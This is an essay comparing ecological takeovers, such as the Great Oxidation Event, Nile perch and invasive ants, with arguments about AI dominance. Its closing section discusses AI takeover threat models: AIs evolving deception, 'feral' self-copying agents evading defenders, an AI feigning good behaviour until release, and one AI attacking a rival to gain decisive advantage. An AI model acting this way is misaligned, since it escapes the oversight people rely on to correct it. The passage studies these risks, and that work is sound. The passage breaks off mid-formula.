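In explanations based on oxygen sinks, researchers often assume that cyanobacteria were already abundant. Ozaki and colleagues questioned this because cyanobacteria had to share light and phosphorus with bacteria that used iron for photosynthesis.

One living example is a strain called KB01, from Kabuno Bay in East Africa. In the laboratory it kept growing after dissolved phosphate had fallen below 4 nanomoles per litre, apparently by using phosphate stuck to rust particles. It also has genes for taking up scarce phosphate, which its group seems to have inherited from a common ancestor. KB01's relatives include bacteria that photosynthesise in the dimmest light on record.

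Ozaki and colleagues then modelled a column of seawater in which light fades with depth while iron and phosphorus rise from below. The iron users need less light, so they can live deeper and reach the rising phosphorus first. They consume it until the iron runs out, and cyanobacteria nearer the surface get the remaining phosphorus. The outcome therefore depends mainly on the ratio of iron to phosphorus in the deep water.

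A rough calculation shows why. Turning one carbon atom from carbon dioxide into sugar takes four electrons, and each iron atom supplies one. The model assumes that cells contain 106 carbon atoms for each phosphorus atom. Iron users therefore need 4 × 106, or 424, iron atoms to use up one phosphorus atom. If the water has fewer, some phosphorus gets past them. The model's results for the whole ocean follow this closely:

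| Iron atoms per phosphorus atom in deep water | Phosphorus that iron users can take | Atmosphere in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Less than 5% | Runaway rise in oxygen |
| 100 | About 24% | Stable at about 1% of today's oxygen |
| 400 | About 94% | Oxygen producers strongly suppressed |
| 700–2,000 (estimate for before 2.5 billion years ago) | All of it | Essentially no oxygen |

Another feedback causes the runaway rise in oxygen. Oxygen rusts iron out of the deep sea, so the iron users decline, cyanobacteria get more phosphorus, and they produce still more oxygen. The model also predicts almost no oxygen at the high early ratios, even without volcanic gases to consume it. Competition alone could therefore have kept oxygen low, although chemical sinks were also removing it.

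The first model's result barely changed when Ozaki and colleagues made the bacteria's growth rates and their needs for light and nutrients ten times larger or smaller. Some other assumptions matter more. The whole-ocean model assumes that iron users take up phosphorus first, which is reasonable only if they lived deeper and took it up well. It also keeps the ratio of iron to phosphorus fixed, although rising oxygen would change it. The model therefore identifies the conditions for a runaway rise but doesn't simulate the whole rise. The estimate of 700–2,000 rests on indirect evidence about ancient seawater.

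Independent evidence supports the importance of phosphorus. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) used ancient carbonate rocks to estimate phosphorus levels in the sea, and found that they fluctuated with carbon isotopes that reflect productivity and oxygen. Phosphorus may have raised oxygen levels, oxygen may have released phosphorus by speeding up the weathering of rocks, or both may have happened.

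### A gradual change or a sudden one

In Ozaki's model, the older bacteria win when there is enough iron because they compete better for phosphorus, not just because they were there first. Olejarz and colleagues showed that being there first can also matter, using a simpler model that tests whether each type of bacteria can grow when rare.

Their model follows the older bacteria, cyanobacteria, iron, phosphate and oxygen. Iron arrives at a rate f₁ and phosphate at a rate f₂, and c is the reproductive rate of cyanobacteria. In an ocean full of the older bacteria, a few cyanobacteria will fail to increase if

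f₁ − f₂ > c − 1/c

Plentiful iron keeps cyanobacteria out, and plentiful phosphate lets them in. If c is 10 and phosphate arrives at a rate of 80, cyanobacteria can invade once the iron supply falls below about 90. Whether the older bacteria can then return depends partly on how fast other chemical processes remove oxygen, because oxygen destroys the iron they need. Two of the settings that Olejarz and colleagues used give these thresholds:

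| | Slower oxygen removal (rate of 80) | Faster oxygen removal (rate of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria can invade if iron supply is | below 90 | below 90 |
| Older bacteria can invade if iron supply is | above 99 | above 83 |
| Between the two thresholds | whichever is established keeps the other out | both persist |

With slower removal, the takeover is sudden and hard to undo. The older bacteria dominate the ocean until the iron supply drops to 90, and they can't return until it rises above 99. With faster removal, the change is gradual, and the two types share the ocean for a while. The numbers are in arbitrary units, so they can't show which of these happened.

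The model assumes that during the long period when cyanobacteria could not spread through the sea, a few kept arriving from refuges such as lakes and rivers with little iron. This is plausible because the oldest branches of the cyanobacterial family tree include many members that live outside the sea.

Olejarz and colleagues also assume in their model that the older bacteria have the advantage wherever iron or a similar substance is available. They base this on places today that have light but no oxygen, where anoxygenic bacteria dominate. Hot springs are a partial exception, since cyanobacteria live in some that contain both iron and a little oxygen. But cyanobacteria were not ecologically important in the springs that had iron and no oxygen.

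### Was there a mass extinction?

Nobody knows whether the Great Oxidation caused a mass extinction, though popular accounts often say that oxygen poisoned most life on Earth. The idea is reasonable, because oxygen gives rise to reactive molecules that damage proteins and DNA, and nearly all organisms had evolved with little of it around. Some lineages very probably died out, but there is no direct evidence of how many.

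Palaeontologists recognise animal extinctions by the disappearance of shells and bones, but microbes rarely fossilise, and those that do often look alike even when their metabolisms differ. Chemical traces in rock can reveal that some organism was using iron or making methane, but a thousand species could leave the same trace as ten. Biologists reconstruct the bacterial family tree from the DNA of living species, so the tree omits any group that died out completely.

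The bacterial family tree contains one indirect hint that early anaerobes, organisms that live without oxygen, went extinct. In *An evolutionary timescale for Bacteria calibrated using the Great Oxidation Event*, a 2023 draft of their 2025 paper, Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues found that lineages able to grow in oxygen began branching faster than the others at about the time of the Great Oxidation Event. They suggest that the extinction of early anaerobes was part of the reason. But the same pattern would appear if no anaerobes had died out and oxygen users had simply diversified in the new habitats.

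Other evidence counts against sudden, near-total destruction. In the draft, 38 of 49 major groups of living bacteria descend from ancestors that could not grow in oxygen, so many anaerobic lines either survived the change or adapted to it. They also had an enormous number of generations in which to adapt. Even the fastest estimates for the disappearance of the sulfur signal are 1–10 million years, and several newer studies suggest that oxygen rose more slowly and haltingly.

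### A later fall in productivity

A separate event, about 400 million years after oxygen first rose, is easily mistaken for evidence of this extinction. In *A productivity collapse to end Earth’s Great Oxidation*, Hodgskiss, Crockford and colleagues (2019) studied nine samples of barite, a sulfate mineral, from the Belcher Islands in subarctic Canada. The sulfate in them formed about 2.02 billion years ago and preserves some oxygen from the air at that time.

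Reactions high in the atmosphere leave oxygen gas slightly short of one isotope, oxygen-17. Photosynthesis adds oxygen without this shortage, so a larger shortage generally means less photosynthesis. The shortage averaged 0.18 parts per thousand in older sulfates from the time of the Great Oxidation and was between 0.55 and 0.78 in the Belcher samples.

How far photosynthesis fell depends on how much oxygen and carbon dioxide the air held. Hodgskiss and colleagues ran their calculation for a range of values and found that photosynthesis must have dropped by more than 80%, even if oxygen levels stayed the same. They thought a tenfold drop more likely, from about 60% of today's rate to about 6%. The fall took less than 90 million years, and the most likely cause was a shortage of nutrients, probably phosphorus.

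This was a fall in how much living things produced, which doesn't show how many species died out. A lake, for example, can lose nine-tenths of its algae and keep every species. Hodgskiss and colleagues write that the drop in productivity exceeded those in the largest known extinctions, but also that the end of the Great Oxidation is "not considered a major biotic event". The organisms that became less productive included the oxygen producers themselves, so the drop was not caused by oxygen poisoning anaerobes.

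### Bacteria that adapted and bacteria that stayed out of the way

To find out when bacteria adapted to oxygen, Davín and colleagues trained a program on species whose oxygen tolerance was already known. The program used a bacterium's genes to predict whether it could grow in oxygen, and was more than 95% accurate. They then reconstructed the probable genes of ancestors across a family tree of 1,007 bacteria and ran the program on those genes. In their draft paper, they identified 84 separate shifts from growing only without oxygen to growing with it.

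Most of the shifts came after the Great Oxidation. The method partly assumes this, because it treats an earlier date as unlikely unless fossils or genetic differences support one. Davín and colleagues tested the assumption using genes that had moved between species, which can happen only if both species were alive at the same time. The dates fit these transfers better with the assumption than without it. The number of early shifts is less certain. The draft counted 16, but University of Bristol's *Scientists use the Great Oxidation Event and how organisms adapted to it* says only that the published study found at least three, the first nearly 900 million years before the event.

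Many bacteria adapted to oxygen by picking up genes for respiration and oxygen defence from unrelated species. The ability to use oxygen thus spread from the few lineages where it began to their competitors.

*Granick revisited* describes how cyanobacteria would have displaced older photosynthetic bacteria from shallow water, because oxygen harmed the older bacteria and destroyed their supplies of iron and sulfide. The older kinds persist where oxygen is scarce, in deeper water and in the lower layers of microbial mats, and live on light that the cyanobacteria above them don't absorb. One of these older kinds, KB01, still uses iron in Kabuno Bay.

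Bacteria that used iron for photosynthesis may also have remained dominant in much of the ocean long after the Great Oxidation. Iron was still common in deep water, and oxygen stayed well below today's level for more than a billion years. Ozaki and colleagues estimate that the ratio of iron to phosphorus was then about a tenth of its earlier value. In their model, that ratio is low enough for cyanobacteria to make some oxygen but high enough for the iron users to keep oxygen levels low.

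In the draft, Davín and colleagues found signs that anaerobic lineages were branching faster than aerobic ones around 200 million years ago, though few branches are available from that period. They suggest that animal guts and rotting plants provided new oxygen-free habitats. Because animals depend on oxygen, the takeover may eventually have created habitats for the kind of organism it had displaced.

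### One metabolism, many carriers

Oxygen-producing photosynthesis spread in two ways. Cyanobacteria diversified into species that live in the sea, in fresh water, in hot springs and on land. And at some point a larger cell took in a cyanobacterium and kept it alive. The descendants of that cyanobacterium became chloroplasts, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis. Unlike respiration, oxygen-producing photosynthesis did not spread to other bacteria by gene transfer, since cyanobacteria are still the only bacteria that have it.

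Oxygen-producing photosynthesis can therefore remain dominant even when cyanobacteria are displaced. When stirring shifted Lake Nieuwe Meer from the cyanobacterium *Microcystis* to diatoms and green algae, the new dominant organisms also produced oxygen, because their chloroplasts descend from cyanobacteria. Organisms that share a metabolism can still compete intensely, and so can AI developers that share a technical method.

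This takeover also added more to the total productivity of life than most of the others did. Hodgskiss and colleagues cite an estimate that oxygen-producing photosynthesis raised that productivity about a thousandfold. The older photosynthesisers lost the sunlit surface, but they had never produced more than a tiny fraction of the increase, so little of it can have come from resources they had been using. Most of what cyanobacteria and their descendants gained was growth that had not been possible before.

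Cyanobacteria released oxygen as waste and could not keep it from other organisms, which used it for respiration and diversified faster once it was available. The change affected the whole planet, but no lineage controlled the result, and many lineages continued to compete, including some of the earlier anaerobes.

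## The conditions under which one type took over

The seven cases of dominance range from a summer bloom in part of a lake to a lasting change in the whole atmosphere.

| Dominant type | Area | Duration so far | Main route | Fate of rivals | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gilbertiodendron dewevrei*, a Congo Basin tree | Some stands cover hundreds of km² | Species present at one site for at least 2,700 years | Probably changes to the forest floor | Scarcer in the stands, common next door | No; measured patches are mostly growing |
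| Various Amazonian trees, and *Dicymbe corymbosa* in Guyana | 2.6% of surveyed plots | Unknown, but *Dicymbe* stands seem to renew themselves | Scarce or harsh soils; for *Dicymbe*, probably resprouting and fungal networks | Common in other forest nearby | No record of it |
| Nile perch | Lake Victoria, 68,800 km² | About 40 years | Predation | About 200 cichlid species missing or extinct | Partly, under heavy fishing |
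| Argentine ant supercolonies | Parts of several continents | Over a century in some places | Competition through numbers | Native ants scarce on invaded ground | Apparently at many sites in New Zealand |
| Cheatgrass and other annual grasses | About a fifth of Great Basin rangeland | Decades | Competition for water, helped by fire | Much reduced, still in the region | On some land, often temporarily |
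| Bloom-forming cyanobacteria | One lake, or part of one | Usually weeks to months, often recurring | Shading rivals in calm or murky water | Recover when conditions change | Yes, usually by winter |
| Photosynthesis that uses water | Most sunlit places on Earth | Over two billion years | Electrons that never run short, then the effects of oxygen | Some survive where oxygen is scarce; extinctions unknown | No |

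### Local dominance, worldwide dominance and extinction

A type can dominate one place, spread across the world or drive its rivals extinct, and no case clearly combines all three. *Gilbertiodendron* dominates its stands without endangering the trees outside them. Argentine ants have spread to several continents, but dry ground stops them. *Impact of the Invasive Argentine Ant in Citrus Agroecosystems* reports that native ants can decline by more than 90% where they invade. Oxygen-producing photosynthesis spread worldwide, but some of the older kinds of photosynthesiser still live where oxygen is scarce.

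Nile perch took over a single lake, Lake Victoria, and probably eliminated hundreds of species. Most of the lake's cichlids lived nowhere else, so a species that disappeared from it was usually extinct. By contrast, tree species displaced by *Gilbertiodendron* can still grow in the neighboring mixed forest.

### What the cases can test

A single takeover without a condition shows that the condition isn't necessary. To test whether a condition is sufficient to produce a takeover, researchers need to look for places where it was present but no type took over. All seven cases are takeovers, so this evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the African lakes where Nile perch are native and stay scarce.

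### A large advantage and a uniform habitat

Nile perch had a large advantage across most of their habitat, because they could eat cichlids almost anywhere in the open lake. Argentine ants also have a large advantage on much of the ground that suits them. Organisms that split water can get electrons wherever there is light, although in the model by Ozaki and colleagues this gave them little advantage while the sea was rich in iron. *Microcystis* has a large advantage only in calm water. The slow spread of *Gilbertiodendron* suggests that its advantage is slight or takes a long time to act, and on the Amazon's scarce soils the winner may have won partly by luck.

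A large advantage therefore helps a type take over but is not necessary. A small one can be enough, given time, as in Hardin's bank. With a priority effect, the winner may even be the weaker competitor, as some of the nectar yeasts were. A large enough advantage is sufficient, but this is true almost by definition unless someone measures the advantage separately from the outcome, as Huisman and colleagues did for plankton.

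Some takeovers happened in uniform habitats with few separate resources. Blooms are one example, since phytoplankton in nutrient-rich water compete mainly for light. The Amazon's swamps and white sands also fit this pattern, and the Great Basin fits it more loosely, since most plants there are short of water. Lake Victoria is the clearest exception, because its cichlids lived in hundreds of different ways and the perch still ate them. A uniform habitat is also not enough for one species to take over. Many phytoplankton species can coexist in seemingly uniform water, which is the paradox Hutchinson tried to explain. Separate resources do seem to affect how many rivals survive, as with the California ants that live underground or are active in cool weather.

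### Changes to the environment

*Gilbertiodendron*, cheatgrass, bloom-forming cyanobacteria and the first oxygen producers all changed their surroundings in ways that favoured them, and *Dicymbe* may do so through its fungal network. But a species can take over without doing this, as Nile perch and Argentine ants did. Even cheatgrass, which benefits from the fires it fuels, has mostly spread without recent fire.

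A type can also harm itself by changing its environment. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues, 2017) describes a cordgrass that spread for five years in the Yangtze estuary and then declined. Its beds had trapped so much sediment that the tide covered them for less time, and dead stems had piled up. In Iceland, an introduced lupin adds nitrogen to the soil, and cow parsley, which needs rich soil, may then replace it.

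Alteration is helpful, then, and probably more so for keeping dominance than for gaining it.

### Absence of enemies

Freedom from enemies can help a species dominate, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Argentine ants escaped many of their enemies, and bloom-forming cyanobacteria usually resist grazers, though they did not in Lake 227 in 1996. *Gilbertiodendron*, however, dominates even though animals damage it heavily, and an organism without enemies can still lose to a better competitor.

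A population can withstand very heavy losses if it replaces them fast enough. Strayer and colleagues report that yearly mortality among introduced zebra mussels in the Hudson River rose from 46% to over 99% in the first 20 years of the invasion, partly because blue crabs ate more of them. The number of mussels did not fall, because enough young ones settled each year to replace the dead.

Enemies may even help the dominant type. *When the novelty wears off* (Dickie, Allen and Waller, 2025) models two plants that share enemies but don't compete for anything. The native plant coexists with these enemies until a faster-growing invader arrives. The invader supports many more of them and survives because it regrows quickly, while the native declines sharply. The model shows that this can happen under simple assumptions, but not how often it does. Common cichlids may have harmed rarer ones in a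 similar way by feeding the perch.

### Rivals that adapt or copy

Lake Victoria's cichlids had only a few generations to adapt to the perch boom, while slower takeovers give rivals more generations to adapt. *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions* (Sheppard, Brian and colleagues, 2026) cites a pooled analysis in which native plants with experience of invaders did better than native plants without it.

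The role of copying is harder to assess, because animals and plants rarely acquire each other's abilities. Sagebrush, for example, cannot copy cheatgrass's habit of setting seed by early summer. A single species may stay dominant only if its rivals cannot copy it, but this can't be tested with the animal and plant cases, because none of them includes rivals that could. Rivals' inability to copy isn't enough to produce dominance, since most species cannot copy their neighbours and most communities stay mixed.

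Oxygenation is the exception, because other lineages came to share the benefits with cyanobacteria. They acquired the ability to use oxygen, and algae also acquired the photosynthesis that releases it. This makes oxygenation the most relevant case for competitors that can copy one another, as AI developers can.

### Disturbance and newcomers

*Microcystis* needs calm water, and *Gilbertiodendron* may need long periods without major disturbance, but cheatgrass benefits from fire and heavy grazing. Disturbance favours whichever type recovers from it faster, so a lack of it helps some dominant types and harms others. A lack of disturbance alone also isn't enough for one type to take over. Most of the Amazon plots had few pioneer trees, which suggests little recent disturbance, yet very few were monodominant.

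Isolation protects a type that is already dominant, but it would have prevented all three invasions, since the perch, the ants and the grass came from elsewhere. A later arrival can also displace a dominant type. Strayer and colleagues describe how zebra mussels often reach new waters first and are displaced a few years later by quagga mussels, which spread less readily but compete better. In the Great Lakes, the two species together became far more numerous after quagga mussels took over, so the zebra mussel's decline did not help native species.

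These conditions seem to work together, and no single kind of organism is especially likely to meet them. *First evidence of a monodominant (Englerodendron, Amherstieae, Detarioideae, Leguminosae) tropical moist forest*, a study of an Ethiopian forest from 21.7 million years ago, reports that monodominant trees occur in at least 24 plant families. In the Amazon, ter Steege and colleagues found no family with more monodominant species than expected by chance.

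### Why the cases give no probability of takeover

Each of the seven cases is in the comparison because one type became dominant, so we can't tell from them how often a given condition leads to dominance. Suppose all seven places shared a condition. It would have led to dominance 70% of the time if only ten places in the world had it, but 0.07% of the time if 10,000 did.

Failed invasions are hard to count because few people notice them. *Advancing the science of microbial symbiosis to support invasive species management* says that little is known about them outside agriculture. Dickie and colleagues add that most research on invasive plants concerns long-established species, partly because their effects are obvious and their populations are large enough to study.

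Failed colonisations are rarely recorded, but one record comes from 53 Spanish wetlands, where 47 species of native waterbird began returning after the sites gained protection. Staff counted breeding birds almost daily each season from 1984 to 2023. In *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa*, Oro and Tirabassi (2026) found that only about 20% of colonisations lasted. The scarcer populations stayed for an average of 4.3 years, so occasional surveys would have missed many of them. These figures measure only persistence, which a species can achieve without becoming dominant.

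Only two of the surveys come close to measuring how often dominance occurs in a broad sample. In one, 2.6% of Amazon plots were monodominant. In the other, about 6% of established introduced plant species had documented harmful effects, which overstates how often they took over. The two figures cannot be meaningfully averaged, because the first is a share of plots at one moment and the second is a share of species over their whole history in a new region. Both suggest that dominance is uncommon in those settings, but neither measures the chance that a competitor with a particular advantage will take over.

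### How long dominance lasts

Some invaders become very abundant and then decline sharply, a pattern ecologists call boom and bust. Strayer and colleagues found that specialists disagreed about how often this happens. Williamson described it as "not common" in a 1996 book on invasions, while Davis called decline after dominance a "common dynamic" in a 2009 book.

Many researchers measure a population's decline by comparing its highest count with the lowest count after it. Because counts fluctuate, this exaggerates the fall. When Strayer's group simulated populations that had levelled off without declining, the method still frequently indicated a bust. Only 16 of the 56 studies that the group reviewed demonstrated what caused the decline.

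Oro and Tirabassi used a method that looks for lasting shifts in the average, which is less prone to this error. Of 102 abundant waterbird populations, 77% rose and then fell at least once. Only 13 populations met a stricter definition, growing from an average of fewer than ten breeding pairs to more than 50 and then losing over half the peak. These birds were native, so their declines also show that a bust need not mean a community has adjusted to a foreign species.

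Population busts may be especially common in ants. *Booms, busts and population collapses in invasive ants* (Lester and Gruber, 2016) reports collapses or substantial declines in nearly all the major invasive species. *Variation in the Persistence and Effects of Argentine Ants* estimates that populations in New Zealand survived 14.1 years on average, though the true figure could be higher if nests were missed. Ant communities in formerly invaded parts of Auckland were indistinguishable from those in places Argentine ants had never invaded.

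Other invaders persist longer or do lasting damage. According to *Dynamics of Marenzelleria spp. Biomass and Environmental Variability*, an introduced crustacean has remained abundant in the eastern Gulf of Finland since the late 1990s. *Above–belowground interactions govern the course and impact of biological invasions* states that some effects cannot be reversed, even by eradicating the invader.

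### Enemies that catch up

A newcomer's freedom from enemies tends to wear off. Dickie and colleagues cite an analysis in which this freedom lasted as little as 50 years for introduced plants. *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants’ introduced and native ranges* predicts that the longest-established introduced plants carry six times as many pathogen species as recent arrivals.

It is less clear that these enemies end dominance. In the Netherlands, introduced plants that arrived longer ago tend to be less dominant locally. Speek, Schaminée and colleagues (2015), in *Local dominance of exotic plants declines with residence time*, tested whether soil enemies explained this, using 20 species that had been in the country for 75–400 years. They grew each species in soil it had already occupied and in a mixture of soils from all the species. If soil enemies were the reason, the older arrivals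 should have done worse in their own soil, but the researchers found no such pattern. All the soil originally came from one floodplain and each growing period lasted only six weeks, so the test could have missed slow or local effects.

Sheppard and colleagues pooled 240 experiments on how native communities hold back introduced plants. Competition from native plants had the strongest effect, followed by above-ground enemies such as grazing animals, while soil enemies had no consistent effect. Resistance weakened with time since introduction, then strengthened again after about 200 years. This trend is based on comparing species with different arrival dates, so resistance may appear to weaken at first partly because the less successful invaders had already disappeared.

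The dominant type can also adapt to its new enemies. *Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations* describes two viruses that people introduced to Australia's rabbits, one in the 1950s and the other in 1995. Each virus cut rabbit densities by more than 90%, but the rabbits and viruses evolved in response to each other, and rabbit numbers recovered both times.

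## Arguments from ecology about whether one AI will dominate

AI systems could displace humans, or one AI could displace the others. Writers often confuse these two kinds of takeover, but either could happen without the other. Nile perch eliminated many cichlid species from Lake Victoria while eating each other's young, and many competing AIs could likewise displace humans. One AI could also outcompete all the others while people kept control of it.

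The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate the risk to humans without settling how many AIs there will be. They define p₁ as the probability that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work better than people, and p₂ as the probability that such AI then takes over the most important decisions. p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and p₄ is the probability that an AI with good goals cannot be corrected if those goals later go wrong. The probability of human extinction or permanent loss of power is then

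p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four are 0.5, the total is about 19%. The formula doesn't depend on whether one AI defeats the rest. Growiec and Prettner add that a lasting balance of power between several AIs would also be bad for humans.

### Natural selection and domestication

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will make AIs selfish and hungry for power. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, explain that he relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, pass on their traits, and leave more or fewer copies depending on those traits. AI systems seem to meet all three, since many different systems exist, developers build new ones from old ones, and some spread more than others. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever AIs help them beat their rivals,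 and he expects those AIs to be deceptive and have weak moral constraints.

This is an argument that AI will displace humans. It gives little reason to expect one AI to eliminate the others, because many competing AIs could share the traits it predicts will spread.

Growiec and Prettner also expect competition to shift power to AI, but their economic argument doesn't require selfish AIs. A firm that insists on slow human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide, so each firm has a reason to give up control, even if all of them would prefer to keep humans in control.

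Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds are gentle because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Similarly, developers currently decide which AI systems to copy, release or scrap. Boudry and Friederich regard AI as domesticated for as long as developers make these decisions, and they expect selection during that time to favour whatever the developers want.

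Boudry and Friederich also argue that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and a serious failure can help bankrupt one. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early fears that competition would erode its standards. But they admit that AI may be harder to regulate. Engineers understand the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, whereas AI has far more uses and its developers often cannot explain how it produces its results.

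The most serious problem with the domestication argument is that developers can select only for what they can observe. An AI that understands how developers select could behave well until it is released. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from.

That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but much of the danger remains. Training might accidentally produce a harmful goal. An AI might also seek power without any evolved selfishness, because resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, a possibility that Boudry and Friederich explicitly set aside. They also warn that domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could select AIs for lethality.

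Even if AI systems were domesticated, one could still dominate the others. Boudry and Friederich note that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals. Cattle became numerous because people wanted them, and a single AI could likewise become dominant because most customers preferred it.

### AI that spreads without permission

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that natural selection could favour the traits he fears in one case, if AIs "go feral", copying themselves and competing for computers and money without human supervision. Even then, intelligent AIs might plan their own development instead of leaving it to selection.

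*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models when a population of AI agents would grow. In the model, agents gain resources from successful attempts, while the defences around them cause losses. If the agents work alone, the population grows only when each agent is capable enough. If they collaborate, a larger population is also more capable, so gains exceed losses once the population passes a critical size.

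For example, suppose defenders shut down 10% of the agents every day, and the population adds new agents at a daily rate of 0.1% times the number of agents in it. A population of 90 adds 9% a day and loses 10%, so it shrinks. A population of 110 adds 11% and grows, although its individual agents are no better. *Dicymbe* trees may depend on numbers in a similar way.

A safety test on a few agents could therefore miss a danger that appears only in a larger group. *Ecology of AI Agents* recommends deploying larger populations gradually and testing how their abilities change as they grow. But the paper's threshold determines only whether a population takes off. Two rival populations could both pass it, and how they competed would then determine whether one displaced the other.

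Biological invasions are a precedent for such an escape. A small number of brown tree snakes reached Guam, probably in cargo, and their descendants eliminated most of the island's native forest birds. A small founding population can therefore be enough, but many introduced species fail to establish themselves or spread, so we can't conclude from Guam that escape usually leads to takeover. People can also watch for escaped AIs and change their defences much faster than birds can evolve, though the AIs may change quickly too.

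The snakes are also no precedent for one AI defeating the others. Guam's birds disappeared without any snake lineage having to eliminate its rivals.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators for assessing AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems, with the aim of informing AI policy. Such indicators could be useful even if AI development doesn't resemble natural selection, because population models can describe growth and competition without assuming that traits evolve.

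### Why stronger species often leave others alone

Most species that humans could eliminate still exist. Some, like honeybees, are useful to people. Others are easier to avoid than to destroy, and people never notice most of the rest. A very capable AI might treat humans in any of these ways. The more capable it was, the more easily it could eliminate humans, but also the more easily it could trade with them or get what it wanted elsewhere.

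Past relations between species are weak evidence for how likely one AI is to dominate, because most pairs of species compete for very little. Humans and deep-sea plankton, for example, rarely need the same resources. AIs and humans might compete for land, electricity and control of institutions, so a fairer comparison would include only species that need the same scarce resource.

One type can also kill another without attacking it. The first oxygen producers harmed older photosynthetic bacteria with the oxygen they released as waste. Similarly, an AI that covered farmland with solar panels could starve people without meaning to. Peaceful coexistence therefore depends on whether the AI's activities leave humans enough to live on.

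Usefulness protects the weaker party only while the stronger one has no cheaper substitute. Bees remain valuable because their pollination would be difficult to replace. Fully capable AI, as Growiec and Prettner define it, could do every economically valuable task better than people, which would remove much of the economic reason to keep humans involved. An AI might still value people for their own sake, but we cannot determine from ecology whether it would.

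### Does a small lead grow?

The argument that one AI will displace the others usually starts from the fact that AI can be copied. Growiec and Prettner point out that a person's abilities are confined to one brain, while an AI's code can run on all available hardware. They expect differences between AIs to compound as each acquires computing power and improves itself, so that one may eventually dominate. Their equations don't model this process, because they describe the whole economy rather than competition between AIs.

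Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and one grows 2.5-fold a year while the other doubles. After ten years the faster one has about nine times as much as the slower one. The slower one's share of their combined resources has fallen from half to about a tenth, even though its own resources have grown about 1,000-fold.

A shared limit could turn this relative decline into displacement, as in Hardin's bank example. If the total supply of chips and electricity were fixed and the faster AI kept the same relative advantage, the slower one would shrink to about a fifth of its original size in ten years. After twenty years it would have about 1% of the total.

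Growiec and Prettner's long-run model has no such limit, because they assume that energy and other necessary equipment will not hold back growth. Their equations also give a reason to doubt that better software would keep one AI growing faster. Once software is plentiful, output becomes

Y ≈ αa_K K

Here Y is output, K is physical capital such as computers and robots, and αa_K is a constant. Because hardware and software complement each other, extra software eventually adds very little without more hardware. If two AIs reached this stage and reinvested the same share of their output, they would grow at the same rate even if one had better algorithms.

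Growiec and Prettner base their expectations of future hardware growth on the historical pace of Moore's Law, which they put at 20–30% a year. Even if two AIs started with equal hardware and one grew its hardware at 30% a year while the other managed 20%, the first would have only about 2.2 times as much after ten years. Their formal model therefore supports the prediction of rapid growth better than the prediction that one AI will dominate.

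Copying software helps a leader expand, but it can also help followers catch up if they obtain the code or work out the method. Boudry and Friederich note that companies borrow ideas from one another and that some release their models openly. Useful features therefore spread between families of AI systems, much as genes for using oxygen spread between unrelated bacteria.

### The shape of growth

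Two AIs might also follow the same growth law, with one starting slightly ahead. Let x be an AI's capability and dx/dt how fast it grows. The table compares a leader that starts at x = 1.1 with a follower that starts at x = 1.0.

| Growth law | Time | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = √x | 20 | 122 | 121 | 1.01-fold |
| dx/dt = x | 5 | 163 | 148 | 1.1-fold |
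| dx/dt = x² | 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11-fold |

In the top row, an AI's proportional growth rate falls as it becomes more capable, so the lead almost disappears. The middle row shows ordinary exponential growth, which preserves any proportional lead, in this case 10%. In the bottom row, the growth rate rises with capability, and the same 10% lead becomes an 11-fold one. How the growth rate changes with capability therefore matters much more than the size of the initial lead.

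Collaboration could produce the explosive pattern. In the example of 90 or 110 agents, the number added each day rises with the square of the population. Under the equation dx/dt = x², the leader would become infinitely capable by time 0.91, which is physically impossible. Growth would have to slow before then, because the agents would run short of computers or worthwhile targets, and the follower might then catch up.

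The follower also retraces the leader's path after a fixed delay. With dx/dt = x², it reaches 110 at about time 0.99, only 0.09 after the leader did. So even an enormous gap can be temporary if the leader leaves its rival alone. To dominate permanently, the leader has to block the follower, take resources it needs, or gain an advantage the follower can never match.

ninjahawk, in *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, makes a much stronger claim. The blog post, which accompanies a project called Singleton Attractor, predicts that one AI will eventually dominate wherever AIs can recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI uses its abilities to become better at improving itself further. The predicted winner is whichever AI first crosses a critical level of capability.

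Self-improvement alone does not produce this result. Greater capability speeds up further improvement in every row of the table, but the relative lead grows in only one. The first AI to cross a threshold wins only if its proportional growth rate then rises or it uses its lead to hold the others back. ninjahawk reports simulations in support of the prediction and says that exceptions require much tighter conditions than earlier work suggests. Simulations can only show what follows from such an assumption, not whether real AI development satisfies it.

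The faster AIs improve themselves, the more a follower's delay would matter. Suppose each new generation of AI takes six months to train and the follower is three months behind. The leader is then never more than one generation ahead. But if an AI could improve its own methods every week without training a new model, the leader could complete about 13 rounds of improvement in the same three months.

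### From a lead to lasting control

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one project dominate the world completely. He thought a single project was more likely to gain this advantage if AI went very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because the leader might finish that transition before its rivals began. He treated whether the project would use the advantage as a separate question.

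The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a model of how a temporary lead could become permanent. The first AI prepares an attack while the second prepares a defence. The attack succeeds only if it comes before the defence is ready, which happens when

attack time < lag time + defence time

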